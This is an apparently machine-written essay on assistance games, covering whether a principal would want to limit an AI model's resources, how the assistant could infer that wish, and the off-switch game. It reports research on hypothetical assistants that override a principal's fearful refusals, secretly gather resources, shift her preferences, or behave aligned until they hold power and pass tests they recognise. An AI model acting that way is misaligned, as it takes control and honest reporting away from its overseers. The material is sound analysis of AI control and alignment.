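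The principal may also care about how the assistant obtained its money. A penalty at the moment of theft covers part of this wish. Suppose she would get no pleasure from a greenhouse built with stolen money. A penalty of 2.7 for the theft gives the right total if the assistant builds the greenhouse, but the penalty remains even if the assistant returns the money the next day. For the reward to treat these cases differently, the state has to record which money was stolen and whether the neighbour has it back.

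Wishes about the assistant's dispositions are harder to express in the reward. A principal might want an assistant that wouldn't empty her account even if it had the password, which it will never get. Abel and colleagues show that no Markovian reward can rank one policy above another if the two differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Recording more history doesn't help, because both policies produce the same history. If the state included the assistant's program, the reward could refer to the program's contents, but in the standard game the assistant's policy is part of the solution, not the state.

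The reward also can't depend directly on what the assistant believes about θ. If the principal values privacy, the reward can penalise the assistant for reading her letters, because reading is an action. But she may also object to the assistant working out from her shopping that she is ill. A record of her shopping doesn't determine what the assistant has concluded, because that depends on the policy it expects her to follow, as it did with the catalogues. So even a reward that depended on the complete history couldn't penalise the inference unless the designer also fixed how the principal behaves.

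Her wishes may also change, but θ stays the same. A constant θ can still describe a predictable change. For example, she might not mind a rich assistant until she retires, and the state can record whether she has retired. The problem is harder if the assistant can influence what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) introduces dynamic-reward Markov decision processes for such cases. In these models, θ represents a person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it. The paper shows that existing alignment methods may give an AI an incentive to influence people in questionable ways.

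Suppose κ is 1 at first, but while the assistant is investing, it persuades the principal not to mind it having money. Investing and keeping the money totals −1 by her original wish, while spending at once totals 0. If each round is instead counted by what she wants at the time, investing totals 1.7, so the assistant has a reason to talk her out of her objection. The standard game doesn't determine which total is right, because in that game her wishes never change.

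### Whether people normally have preferences about their assistants

Designers would have little reason to include these wishes if hardly anyone had them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, which score how desirable different outcomes are, from modification. For example, a system whose goal is to win at chess has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, because it would win fewer games with a different one.

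Omohundro allows for exceptions. In his talk, he gives the example of a system whose utility is the total time its stored utility function has the value zero. The best thing it can do is change that function. He calls this a "very obscure, reflective utility function" and doubts that anyone would want to build such a system. The other exceptions are a system that deletes parts of a very large utility function to save space, and one that adds a desire for revenge to deter attackers.

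In *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that powerful AIs, like humans, will probably tend to have objectives that refer to the agent itself. He is thinking of his act-based agents, whose users have preferences about what their AI systems are like. If a user wants to be able to modify the agent's utility function, the agent has a reason not to protect that function from change. Christiano says that such preferences don't appear to be unstable.

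The two views partly concern different systems. Omohundro starts with a goal, such as chess, that has nothing to do with the system pursuing it. Christiano starts with a person who has to live with the system. An assistance game is closer to Christiano's case because its reward comes from a person. If he is right about people, a reward space that covers only greenhouses and workshops, or only paperclips and staples, leaves out something most principals care about.

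His argument doesn't show that most people want a less powerful assistant. He thinks it is easy to predict that people want the off button to work and don't want their AI to lie to them. It is harder to predict how much money they would want the AI to control, and some users might be glad for it to control a lot as long as they could direct it. The sign and size of κ therefore have to come from evidence about the particular principal.

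Christiano also describes an approval-directed agent, which depends less on the designer's choice of reward. It represents a person's preferences by her answers to questions of the form "how happy would you be if I did a?" She can take into account where the money came from or what sort of assistant she would end up with, even if the designer never thought of either. But she can object only to things she knows about or can foresee. If the assistant asks whether it may invest her money and she doesn't realise that it will control the proceeds, her answer won't reflect how much she would mind that.

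## Why the game leaves out distrust of the assistant

A principal may want a weak assistant because she dislikes its having power, a dislike that κ measured in the greenhouse reward. She may also want one because she fears that it has misunderstood her or is pursuing a different goal, in which case a powerful assistant could do her more harm than a weak one. To tell these motives apart, we can ask whether she would still object to a powerful assistant if she knew for certain that it served her reward. She would if she disliked its power, but if she had only been afraid, she would let it gather whatever resources it could use.

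A reward can include the person's dislike of something, provided the state records the thing she dislikes. But an assistance game leaves out her fear that the assistant is misaligned.

### What the principal knows about her assistant

Both players in an assistance game know that they share a reward. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the only private information is θ, the reward parameter, which only the person knows. She can't suspect the assistant of having a different objective, because she knows that the game allows only assistants that share her reward.

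The person in the game still has some reason to fear that the assistant will make a mistake. If it thinks she probably wants a workshop, it may build one when she wants a greenhouse. But she can work out what it believes, so she knows exactly what it has got wrong and can correct it by picking up the glass catalogue. She would therefore have little reason to limit its resources unless she had no way to teach it.

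Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real assistant would also face "strategic uncertainty", but this concerns coordination, not what either player wants.

### A principal who isn't sure

The following extension is only an illustration and is not part of CIRL. In the two-date example, an aligned assistant that will learn the goal at date 2 gains the principal 2 by gathering (9 instead of 7). Suppose she thinks the assistant is misaligned with probability m, and that a misaligned assistant would cost her 100 more if it had gathered than if it hadn't. Permitting it to gather changes her average total by

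2(1 − m) − 100m = 2 − 102m

She should permit gathering only if m is below 2/102, or about 0.02. She should therefore refuse an assistant she considers 97% likely to be aligned (m = 0.03), even if she has no dislike of powerful assistants. In general, the threshold is G/(G + L), where G is what she gains from gathering in the good case and L is what she loses in the bad one.

If the gain and the loss both grow in proportion to the amount the assistant gathers, the threshold is the same for every amount, so the person should allow everything or nothing. A partial limit makes sense when the possible harm grows faster than the possible help. Suppose letting the assistant gather a share x of the full amount brings either a gain of 2x or a loss of 100x². If m, the chance of the loss, is 5%, she should refuse the full amount but allow about 19% of it.

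CIRL fixes m at zero, so in this example the principal always gains by letting the assistant gather. Allowing a positive m would change both the answer and the structure of the game. The assistant would have private information about its own objective. A misaligned assistant would receive a different reward from the principal's, so the imaginary coordinator in the proof by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could no longer stand in for both players. A misaligned assistant might also imitate an aligned one until it had the resources.

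The players can now disagree about gathering even if the assistant knows θ perfectly. An assistant built on the CIRL model assumes it is aligned and calculates a gain of 2. If the principal puts m at 5%, she calculates a loss of 3.1. She can't resolve the disagreement by asking the assistant whether it is aligned, since a misaligned assistant would also say yes.

### How the assistant reads her refusal

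If the person refuses because she fears the assistant, the assistant has to explain her refusal with a model that leaves out that fear. Its conclusion therefore depends on what it assumes about people.

If the assistant assumes that the principal always chooses what is best according to θ, which defines her reward, it must conclude from her refusal to let it gather resources that gathering would lower her reward. It infers that she dislikes it having resources, and respects this as a taste. This protects her only partly. An assistant that thinks she dislikes it having money may learn bricklaying instead, but a principal who fears the assistant would also object to a skill it could misuse. The assistant also won't expect her to relent as she comes to trust it, because θ is constant.

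If the assistant assumes that its principal sometimes makes mistakes, and its reward space includes no principal who would mind it holding resources, it must treat every refusal as an error. Most cases are less extreme. Suppose the assistant initially thinks there is a 1% chance that she dislikes its holdings. Gathering resources would lower her reward by 10 if she does and raise it by 2 if she doesn't, so the assistant gathers them unless it puts the chance that she does above one in six. Suppose also that a principal who dislikes the holdings would always refuse. If other principals refuse by mistake 1% of the time, her refusal raises the chance to about 50%, and the assistant holds back. If they refuse by mistake 20% of the time, her refusal raises it only to about 5%, and the assistant gathers anyway.

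A richer model of people would let the principal have false beliefs. The assistant could then recognise that she was afraid of it, but it would consider her fear unfounded. It might do best to show her evidence that it was aligned. If it had no evidence that would convince her, secretly gathering resources would still add 2 to her reward, unless θ also included an objection to being overruled. Understanding her fear therefore doesn't give the assistant enough reason to respect it.

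An assistant is useful partly because it will overrule people. In his 2021 thesis, Hadfield-Menell studies a robot that takes orders from a person and shows that it can improve on her performance only by deviating from those orders. An assistant that corrects her mistakes would also treat an order she gave out of distrust as a mistake, and override it.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) models the reverse kind of doubt, in which the agent is unsure how rational the human is. The agent typically becomes more likely to ask her as it becomes less sure which game it is playing. But if it expects her to choose the worst option, it never has a reason to ask, however unsure it is about the game. A person whose fearful refusals looked irrational to her assistant could therefore end up with less say over what it did.

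### Agents with interests of their own

Economists who study delegation usually start from an agent whose interests differ from the principal's. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises the main results. Jensen and Meckling (1976) found that delegating saves the principal's attention but creates risks when objectives diverge and monitoring is expensive. According to Dessein (2002), delegation is efficient only if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A principal who must countersign every payment keeps formal authority over the assistant's account, but she may lose real authority if the assistant chooses which payments to show her and how to describe them.

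The CIRL paper contrasts AI with employees and traces all misalignment in AI to missing information. It bases this on the claim that if we could characterise the correct reward function, we could program it into the machine. This claim assumes that the machine will pursue the right reward once someone has written it down. The principal in the m example may doubt that, or she may doubt that anyone wrote down the right reward in the first place.

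*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) is less optimistic than the CIRL paper, published two years earlier with the same first author. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield agree that designing an AI is cooperative in principle, because the human sets the goal. But the system acts on its stated reward, and they consider errors in stated rewards routine and largely unavoidable, much like gaps in contracts. Once designers have set the reward and begun training, any such error puts the human and the AI in a strategic game, where each may increase its own reward at the other's expense. They call a system "weakly strategic" if this is its only conflict with people, and "strongly strategic" if it could also rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate humans.

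In the economic theory of property rights, when a contract can't cover everything, ownership should go to the party whose unwritten decisions matter more for joint profit. Sometimes the best solution is to sell the firm to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret "selling the firm" to an AI as giving it the true human utility function. CIRL assumes something close to this from the start, which is why letting the AI hold resources looks so harmless there. If the AI's reward is wrong, giving it the firm's assets is not equivalent to selling it the firm, because it lacks the firm's true objective.

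They also suggest a way for the principal to learn about m. A badly aligned system loses more from human intervention than a well-aligned one, so a system's willingness to seek human input might be evidence of its alignment. In the m example, an aligned assistant loses only 2 if the principal refuses, while a misaligned one loses whatever use it had planned for the resources. But counting how often a system asks isn't enough, because a misaligned system could ask about unimportant decisions and not about the ones that affect its own goals.

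### Games in which the human doubts the AI

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) analyse a game close to the m example. A designer decides which patients should receive a risky treatment, gaining 1 for each patient treated correctly and losing 1 for each patient treated wrongly. The AI knows how the patients' attributes relate to their need for treatment. The designer doesn't, but can choose which attributes the AI may use. An aligned AI reports the truth. A misaligned AI wants to hurt the designer and can lie, as long as its report is consistent with what the designer already knows.

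Let α be the probability that the AI is misaligned. Suppose that in each known subgroup, either fewer than a third or more than two thirds of the patients need treatment. The designer should then give the AI full scope when α is below ½ and shut it out when α is above ½. This matches the threshold G/(G + L) when the gain G and the loss L are equal. The threshold is much lower for the principal in the m example because she could lose 50 times what she could gain.

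A partial limit is best when need is more evenly balanced, with α between ⅓ and ½. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and an attribute separates exactly those patients from the other 60%. A misaligned AI can claim that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This fits the known total of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie and treats only people who don't need it. Full scope therefore yields 0.4 at best and −0.6 at worst. If the designer instead picks an attribute that separates just under 20% of patients, the results are about 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst.

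Fudenberg and Liang derive a limit on the AI's influence from doubt about its aims, without assuming that the designer dislikes powerful AI. Their worst case is severe, since the misaligned AI wants the exact opposite of what the designer wants and nature is also as unhelpful as possible. Their limit also applies to information in a single decision, whereas an assistant that gathers resources could use early gains to get more later.

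Resources are closer to what Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call an agent's reach, the acts available to it. Their question, which they describe as prior to CIRL's, is when we should delegate to an AI at all if we are unsure whether it is aligned. They point out that the classic economic models don't answer this either, because those models assume the principal knows how biased her agent is.

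In one of their examples, an agent has the same beliefs and values as the principal but can open two extra boxes, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. Those boxes alone make it rational for her to delegate. Having more options can even justify delegating to an agent that tries to harm her, if its worst option is better for her than her own best one. But if the extra options include much worse ones, delegating can leave her much worse off. A principal can therefore reasonably employ an assistant and still refuse to let it gather resources, because she accepted the risk of an assistant with only the options it has now.

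Herrmann and colleagues also prove that if a person is willing to let an agent make every decision in a sufficiently rich set, she must expect to share its preferences once she knows its beliefs and values. Delegating only a particular kind of decision requires less agreement. If an assistant can buy influence over any kind of decision, the agreement she needs to expect is closer to the stronger requirement.

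If the principal can't limit the assistant, she may be able to test it. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) considers a principal who can neither restrict a possibly misaligned AI's options nor punish it. She tests the AI on simulated tasks that it can't tell from real ones. With enough tests, she can expose a misaligned AI, or induce it to behave well, as reliably as she likes. In the m example, suppose m starts at 10%, and each test catches a misaligned assistant half the time and never fails an aligned one. After three passes, m falls to about 1.4%, so she should let the assistant gather resources. The calculation fails if a misaligned assistant can recognise the tests and pass them all.

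### The well-meaning master

Some philosophers would object to a powerful assistant even if m were zero. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes a tradition that equates freedom with not living under a master. People lack this freedom if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does: "the subjects of a kindly master were subjects still". By this standard, a principal isn't free if her perfectly loyal assistant could empty her account whenever it judged that best.

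The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Republicanism*, reports an objection that goes back to William Paley in 1785. Critics say that this freedom, called non-domination, is just security against interference. If they are right, the complaint about the assistant is just the fear of misalignment, and knowing that m is zero answers it. Republicans reply that a kind master may be unlikely to interfere but is no less a master. They want to reduce his power or other people's dependence on him, and improving his character doesn't do that.

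Someone can have power over another person without dominating them. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. On a democratic reading of non-domination, Bob doesn't dominate her, because he answers to her for how he uses the keys. An assistant could likewise control a large account without dominating the person it serves, if that person could direct or recall the money.

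A defender of assistance games can reply that θ could include a preference for non-domination. The reward could be higher in states where the bank requires her countersignature, and an assistant that knew this might give up sole control of its account. The game can then represent her wish, but the assistant would still weigh it against everything else she wants, as it did with her wish to hold the money herself. That is acceptable if non-domination is one good among others, but the philosopher Rainer Forst suggests that it is a constraint on how anyone may pursue those goods, in which case it shouldn't be weighed against them.

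The reply also depends on her having the preference. If she is content to live under a benevolent assistant, θ contains no objection to its unchecked power, so the game includes no loss to her from that power. A republican would say that she is still subject to a master.

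## How an assistant could learn that its principal wants a limit

Suppose the principal wants her assistant to hold little money, and the reward space includes this preference. The assistant initially assigns a 5% probability to her having it. It could ask her, but it may also be able to infer the preference from what she does.

### Why everyday behaviour reveals little

By Bayes' rule, an action changes the assistant's belief only if some kinds of principal are more likely to take it than others. Most of what people do with resources doesn't meet this condition. Someone who saves money, works overtime and buys tools evidently finds resources useful in her own hands, but she might do this whether or not she minded having a rich assistant. If the assistant concluded from her savings that she would like it to save too, it would make much the same mistake as the robot that sees her enjoy coffee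 and gets some for itself.

The assistant also seldom sees its own power vary. In the greenhouse reward, the principal loses κ for each unit of money in the assistant's account. If the account holds one unit whatever she does, all her options lose the same amount, so her choice between them doesn't depend on κ. The assistant could watch her make such choices for a year and still put the probability at 5%. It can learn about κ only from choices that affect what it holds or can do, such as whether she gives it a password. Someone with a new assistant may have made very few of these choices.

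### The ceiling on literal inference

Even when she does make such a choice, it may have more than one explanation. Lazarski and Fisac analyse a robot that reads actions literally, assuming the person is only trying to get the task done, not to communicate. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. Putting a block at the side is therefore the only correct move for the first shape, but one of two correct moves for the second.

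Let b be the robot's prior probability for the first shape. A perfectly rational person who wants that shape always puts her block at the side, and one who wants the second shape does so half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the robot's probability for the first shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an upper bound, because the calculation assumes that she makes no mistakes. If b is below ⅓, the result is below ½, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. She can't prevent this, because putting her own block on top would also lead to the wrong shape. More generally, if an action is one of k optimal actions under the first goal and one of m under the second, the posterior is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

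Now suppose a principal who wants a limit does a household task herself, because leaving it to the assistant would mean giving it money. One who doesn't mind is indifferent, and equally likely to do the task or leave it. With a prior of 0.05, seeing her do the task raises the probability that she wants a limit to only about 0.095. In the two-date example, where gathering lowers the total by 20 if she minds, the assistant gathers whenever that probability is below 0.1, so it still gathers after seeing her do the task.

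Repeated observations can help. If a principal who didn't mind would make a new random choice each time, every further task the principal did herself would double the odds that she minds, and the probability would reach about 63% after five tasks. But if she does things herself out of habit, the later tasks add little evidence.

Evidence against a limit can be much stronger. Under the same assumption of perfect rationality, a principal who wants a limit never leaves a task to the assistant. If she left it one task because she had flu, the assistant would rule out that she wants a limit. If it allowed a 10% chance of such a lapse, the probability that she wants one would still fall from 5% to about 1%.

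### How teaching breaks the ceiling

The ceiling exists because a principal who doesn't mind sometimes does the task herself. If she knows that the assistant is learning from her, she has a reason to leave the task to it, because doing it herself might make the assistant hold back, which she doesn't want. A principal who minds still does the task herself, so an assistant that expects its principal to teach in this way can tell the two apart.

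Lazarski and Fisac prove that when each goal has its own best actions for a human teaching the robot, the probability the robot assigns to the true goal approaches 1 as the human approaches perfect rationality. In the household example, one task could then convince the assistant, despite its prior of 0.05.

The reason to teach can be very weak, however. A literal assistant in this example gathers whether or not she does the task, because the probability that she minds stays below 0.1. It is about 0.095 if she does the task and zero if she leaves it to the assistant. If the assistant never made mistakes, a principal who didn't mind would have no reason to avoid doing the task herself. Lazarski and Fisac avoid this problem by having the human imagine a slightly noisy robot, which becomes a little less likely to choose an action as its belief shifts against that action. In their block example,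 if the prior is below ⅓, the human's advantage from teaching shrinks exponentially as the imagined robot becomes less noisy. A perfectly rational human would still respond to this advantage, but a real person might not notice it. A real household would probably do better to agree on a signal in advance.

Their proof that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies also requires that the principal lose nothing by teaching. A principal who would have to give up an afternoon to do the task might not bother. Even if she does the task, she might do it for some other reason, such as enjoying it. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that she minds its holdings, a 20% chance that she enjoys the task, and a 75% chance of neither. If it reads her literally, seeing her do the task raises the probability that she minds to 8%. If it correctly expects a principal with neither motive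 to leave the task to it, the probability still rises only to 20%. Lazarski and Fisac leave cases like this, where one action is best for several goals, to future work.

### What silence means

The assistant can also learn from objections that the principal doesn't make. Suppose it opens an account, tells her about it and hears nothing. Let b again be the prior probability that she minds, and o the probability that she would have objected if she did. If a principal who doesn't mind never objects, silence lowers b to

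b(1 − o) / (1 − bo)

If the prior probability that the principal minds is 0.05, her silence lowers it to about 0.005 if she would have objected 90% of the time, but only to about 0.04 if she would have objected 20% of the time. The difference matters if gathering would harm her a lot. In the version of the two-date example where gathering is worth -200 to a principal who minds, the assistant gathers only when the probability is below 0.01, so it would gather in the first case but not the second.

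The assistant needs to know why its principal might have stayed quiet. She may not have noticed the account, may not have understood what the assistant could do with it, or may have thought objecting was pointless. If the assistant hasn't yet opened an account, she has had nothing to object to, so it should learn nothing from her silence.

Repeated silence can be misleading too. Suppose the assistant sends her ten monthly statements and she never replies. If a principal who minded had a separate 20% chance of objecting to each one, the probability that she minds would fall to about 0.006. But if the 20% is the chance that she reads her statements at all, ten silences are no more informative than one, and the probability stays at about 0.04. An assistant that confused the two cases would wrongly treat unread statements as permission to gather resources.

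### Wrong guesses about teaching

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching. In the paper's example, the robot knows that walking on pavement is allowed and has to learn whether walking on grass is allowed too. If it is, a person who isn't teaching chooses between the two surfaces at random, while a teacher always walks on the grass. A robot that expects teaching therefore concludes that grass is forbidden when it sees someone on the pavement. That conclusion is too strong if the person was only going for a walk.

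They prove a ranking of the four human-robot pairings, with possible ties, for any game in which both players receive the same payoff. From best to worst, the pairings are a teaching human with a robot that expects teaching, a teaching human with a literal robot, a literal human with a literal robot, and a literal human with a robot that expects teaching. The proof needs only that each robot is the best response to the human it expects, and that the teaching human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does.

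The ranking doesn't settle how large the differences are. In the household example, with a loss of 20 for a principal who minds, the average totals are:

| | Assistant reads her literally | Assistant expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| She acts literally | 8.0 | 7.95 |
| She teaches | 8.0 | 8.9 |

The literal assistant always gathers, while the assistant that expects teaching gathers only if the principal leaves the task to it. Expecting teaching loses 0.05 if she isn't teaching, because the assistant sometimes holds back when she wouldn't have minded it gathering, and gains 0.9 if she is. In this example, the assistant should expect teaching if there is more than about a 5% chance that she is teaching.

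An assistant that expects its principal to teach it can be too cautious in response to what she does, but it can also be too incautious when she says nothing, because it assumes she would have objected if she minded. Suppose it thinks a principal who minded would object 90% of the time, but the true figure is 20%. In the case where she could lose 200, it gathers resources when it should have held back, which lowers the average total by about 6.

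Milli and Dragan also tested their theory on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved around a grid whose coloured tiles could be safe or dangerous. Some scored points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's points. The robots had to infer from people's moves which colours were safe. The literal robot did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant.

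Part of the explanation is that only 70% of the people who were supposed to be teaching fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations with this much variation, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model fell to 90%, which would still have been higher than the literal robot's. Milli and Dragan infer that people also differed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help, and they prove that a better predictive model can even make a robot worse at inferring goals.

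Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects people to teach it responds more to what they do, which gives them more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. This helps a principal who knows how the assistant will interpret her actions, but is less useful to someone who doesn't realise that leaving a task to the assistant counts as a message.

### Evidence in the existing state of the world

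The assistant can also look for evidence of what the principal did before it arrived. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) note that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way. Alice has been moving around the room and the vase is still intact, so she probably took care not to break it. Their algorithm considers the histories that could have led to the present state and looks for the reward that makes this state most likely.

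An assistant might find similar evidence of a limit in its principal's household. If she arranged for her bank to require a countersignature, or gave a previous assistant only a small allowance when she could easily have given more, she probably had a reason for the restriction.

But the method can't detect a wish that has never affected the person's behaviour. In one test by Shah and colleagues, the vase was nowhere near any route Alice would have taken, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. Someone who has never had the chance to own a powerful assistant is in a similar position. The robot did avoid the vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which she could have broken it. Two comparison methods that penalised changes to the room also avoided the vase, without inferring anything about Alice.

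Shah and colleagues point out a related problem: their method wouldn't infer wishes that come true without human effort. For example, it wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because people didn't put it there. Similarly, a principal whose earlier assistants were all too simple to manage money never had to do anything to keep them poor, so the method wouldn't infer a wish to limit their resources.

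The method can also misinterpret how people use resources. In another test, Alice had used one of two batteries to keep a toy train running. The algorithm inferred that she wanted the train to run, but also that she didn't want batteries, because the evidence made the two wishes hard to tell apart. It might conclude that a principal who had spent her savings on glass disliked having money. In a third test, the robot saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples, and picked more. A full savings account could therefore lead an assistant to gather resources, even if the principal wanted only her own account to grow.

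How much the assistant infers depends on how long it thinks its principal has been acting. The longer a vase has survived around Alice, the stronger the evidence that she cares about it. Similarly, if the principal hasn't given the assistant her passwords, it will treat this as stronger evidence that she wants a limit if it believes she has had ten years to do so than if it believes she has had a week. If it overestimates that time, it could infer a limit she doesn't want.

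These tests used small grids and gave the robot the rules in advance. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the algorithm learned to reproduce a particular skill from a single state. This work addressed the difficulty of simulating the past in a more complex world, but the algorithm still could not detect a wish that has left no trace in the present state.

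### What an assistant trained in Minecraft learned

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant on a much larger assistance game, in which it helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Correctly placing or breaking a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1 point.

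A standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about the house were wrong and lost points. Its best version built only about 7% of the house. That version rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

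Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the person's goal and actions, then plans with those predictions. With the same simulated person, it built 27% of the house and reduced her building actions from 200 to 158.

They then used a more realistic simulated person to compare their assistant with two others. One had learned to predict what people would build next, much like a code-completion tool. The other was trained further to imitate an expert human helper, as in the first stage of training many chatbots.

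| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what people build | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The simulated person that most accurately predicted real people's actions did not produce the best assistants. This fits Milli and Dragan's claim that a better predictive model of people doesn't always help an assistant infer their goals.

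In the *AssistanceZero* user study, 16 people each built the same house in four conditions: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

Participants who worked with a building assistant were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls one block too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others. An assistant could learn about a limit in a similar way. If the principal took back one unit of money, the assistant might return the rest.

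But the experiments don't test this, because the assistant had no need to gather anything. In one version of the game, players have to collect blocks from a supply at the side of the map and can give them to each other. The researchers used the other version, in which everyone has unlimited blocks. They consider it harder for an assistant because the assistant "cannot simply collect resources to help the human". They evidently expected gathering to be an easy way to help when blocks are scarce.

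None of the goals concerns the assistant's holdings either. The state includes what each player is carrying, but each goal is only an arrangement of blocks, and the reward depends only on how close the building is to it. None of the game's 10⁴⁰⁰ possible principals cares how many blocks the assistant has. The assistant therefore starts with zero probability that its principal wants a limit, and no correction could teach it otherwise. The researchers could test whether an assistant can learn about a limit by using the version with scarce blocks and adding some principals who want the assistant to carry few of them.

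Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could train language models in a similar way, using written task descriptions as the possible goals and a second model to judge whether the assistant had completed each task. A description could easily include a limit, such as a ban on opening accounts in the assistant's own name. But the assistant would have a reason to look for such limits only if some of its training descriptions contained them.

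### Guarantees for learning in repeated games

The Minecraft results don't guarantee how well an assistant will learn in other games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives such a guarantee for a simpler game that lasts T rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies they could have chosen if they had known all the preferences in advance.

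The paper gives efficient algorithms for both players that earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the benchmark's total reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing policy changes, the shortfall grows only as about √T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 1 − 1/e unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most researchers think is false.

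The fraction comes from diminishing returns. The assistant chooses a response to each action the human might take, and she takes whichever action gets her the best result. Another response adds less when the assistant already has many useful ones. The learning method also requires the human to change her policy rarely and the assistant to adapt quickly when she does.

An assistant could meet this guarantee without learning about a limit. Suppose that in 5% of rounds the principal minds the assistant gathering. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, the totals from the two-date example are 1 for gathering when she doesn't mind, 0 for gathering when she does, and 0.9 for working in either case. A pair with a clear signal would average 0.995. An assistant that ignored her and always gathered would average 0.95, which is more than 95% of that benchmark.

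Learning is also easier in these games than it would be for an assistant managing someone's money. The assistant sees the reward after every round, which it never does in the basic assistance game, so a principal's dislike of what it did would show up directly in its score. Nothing carries over between rounds in these games, so the assistant can't build up money that the principal might object to. The researchers leave open the case of a long interaction under one fixed preference, as when an assistant looks after the same person's savings for years.

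## Asking permission and accepting a veto

An assistant can tell its principal how it plans to gather resources and wait for her answer, rather than guess from household habits whether she would object. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an assistant has a reason to wait.

### The off-switch game

The game concerns a single action. Let U be what the action is worth to the principal compared with doing nothing, which counts as 0. She knows U, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

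- It can act at once without consulting her, which brings U.
- It can switch itself off, which brings 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which brings U, or switches it off, which brings 0.

A rational principal lets the assistant go ahead whenever U is at least 0, so waiting brings the larger of U and 0. An assistant that doesn't wait has to choose before it knows U, and the best average it can get is the larger of E[U] and 0. Waiting is never worse, because

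E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

In every case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through Russell's example of a robot, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is more confident that Alice will want the booking, and asking is only slightly better, at 40.5 compared with 40 for booking without asking.

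The veto has this value because Alice uses it when the booking would be bad for her. If lightning switched Rob off at random, he would never do better by waiting to see whether it struck than by choosing the better of booking and doing nothing.

### Permission to gather

In the two-date example, the assistant can either gather resources or work, and working is worth 7. Suppose again that gathering is worth 9 if the principal doesn't mind and −11 if she does, and that the assistant assigns probability q to her minding. Suppose also that asking her takes time and attention worth 0.5, and that she answers correctly.

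| Plan | Average total | At q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Work without asking | 7 | 7 |
| Gather without asking | 9 − 20q | 8 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 8.5 − 2q | 8.4 |

At q = 0.05, the assistant asks. Asking beats gathering unasked only when q is above about 0.028, because asking always loses 0.5 and prevents a loss of 18 with probability q. An assistant that puts q at 0.01 therefore gathers without asking, although it would ask if asking lost nothing. When q is above 0.75, the assistant expects a refusal and does the work without asking or gathering.

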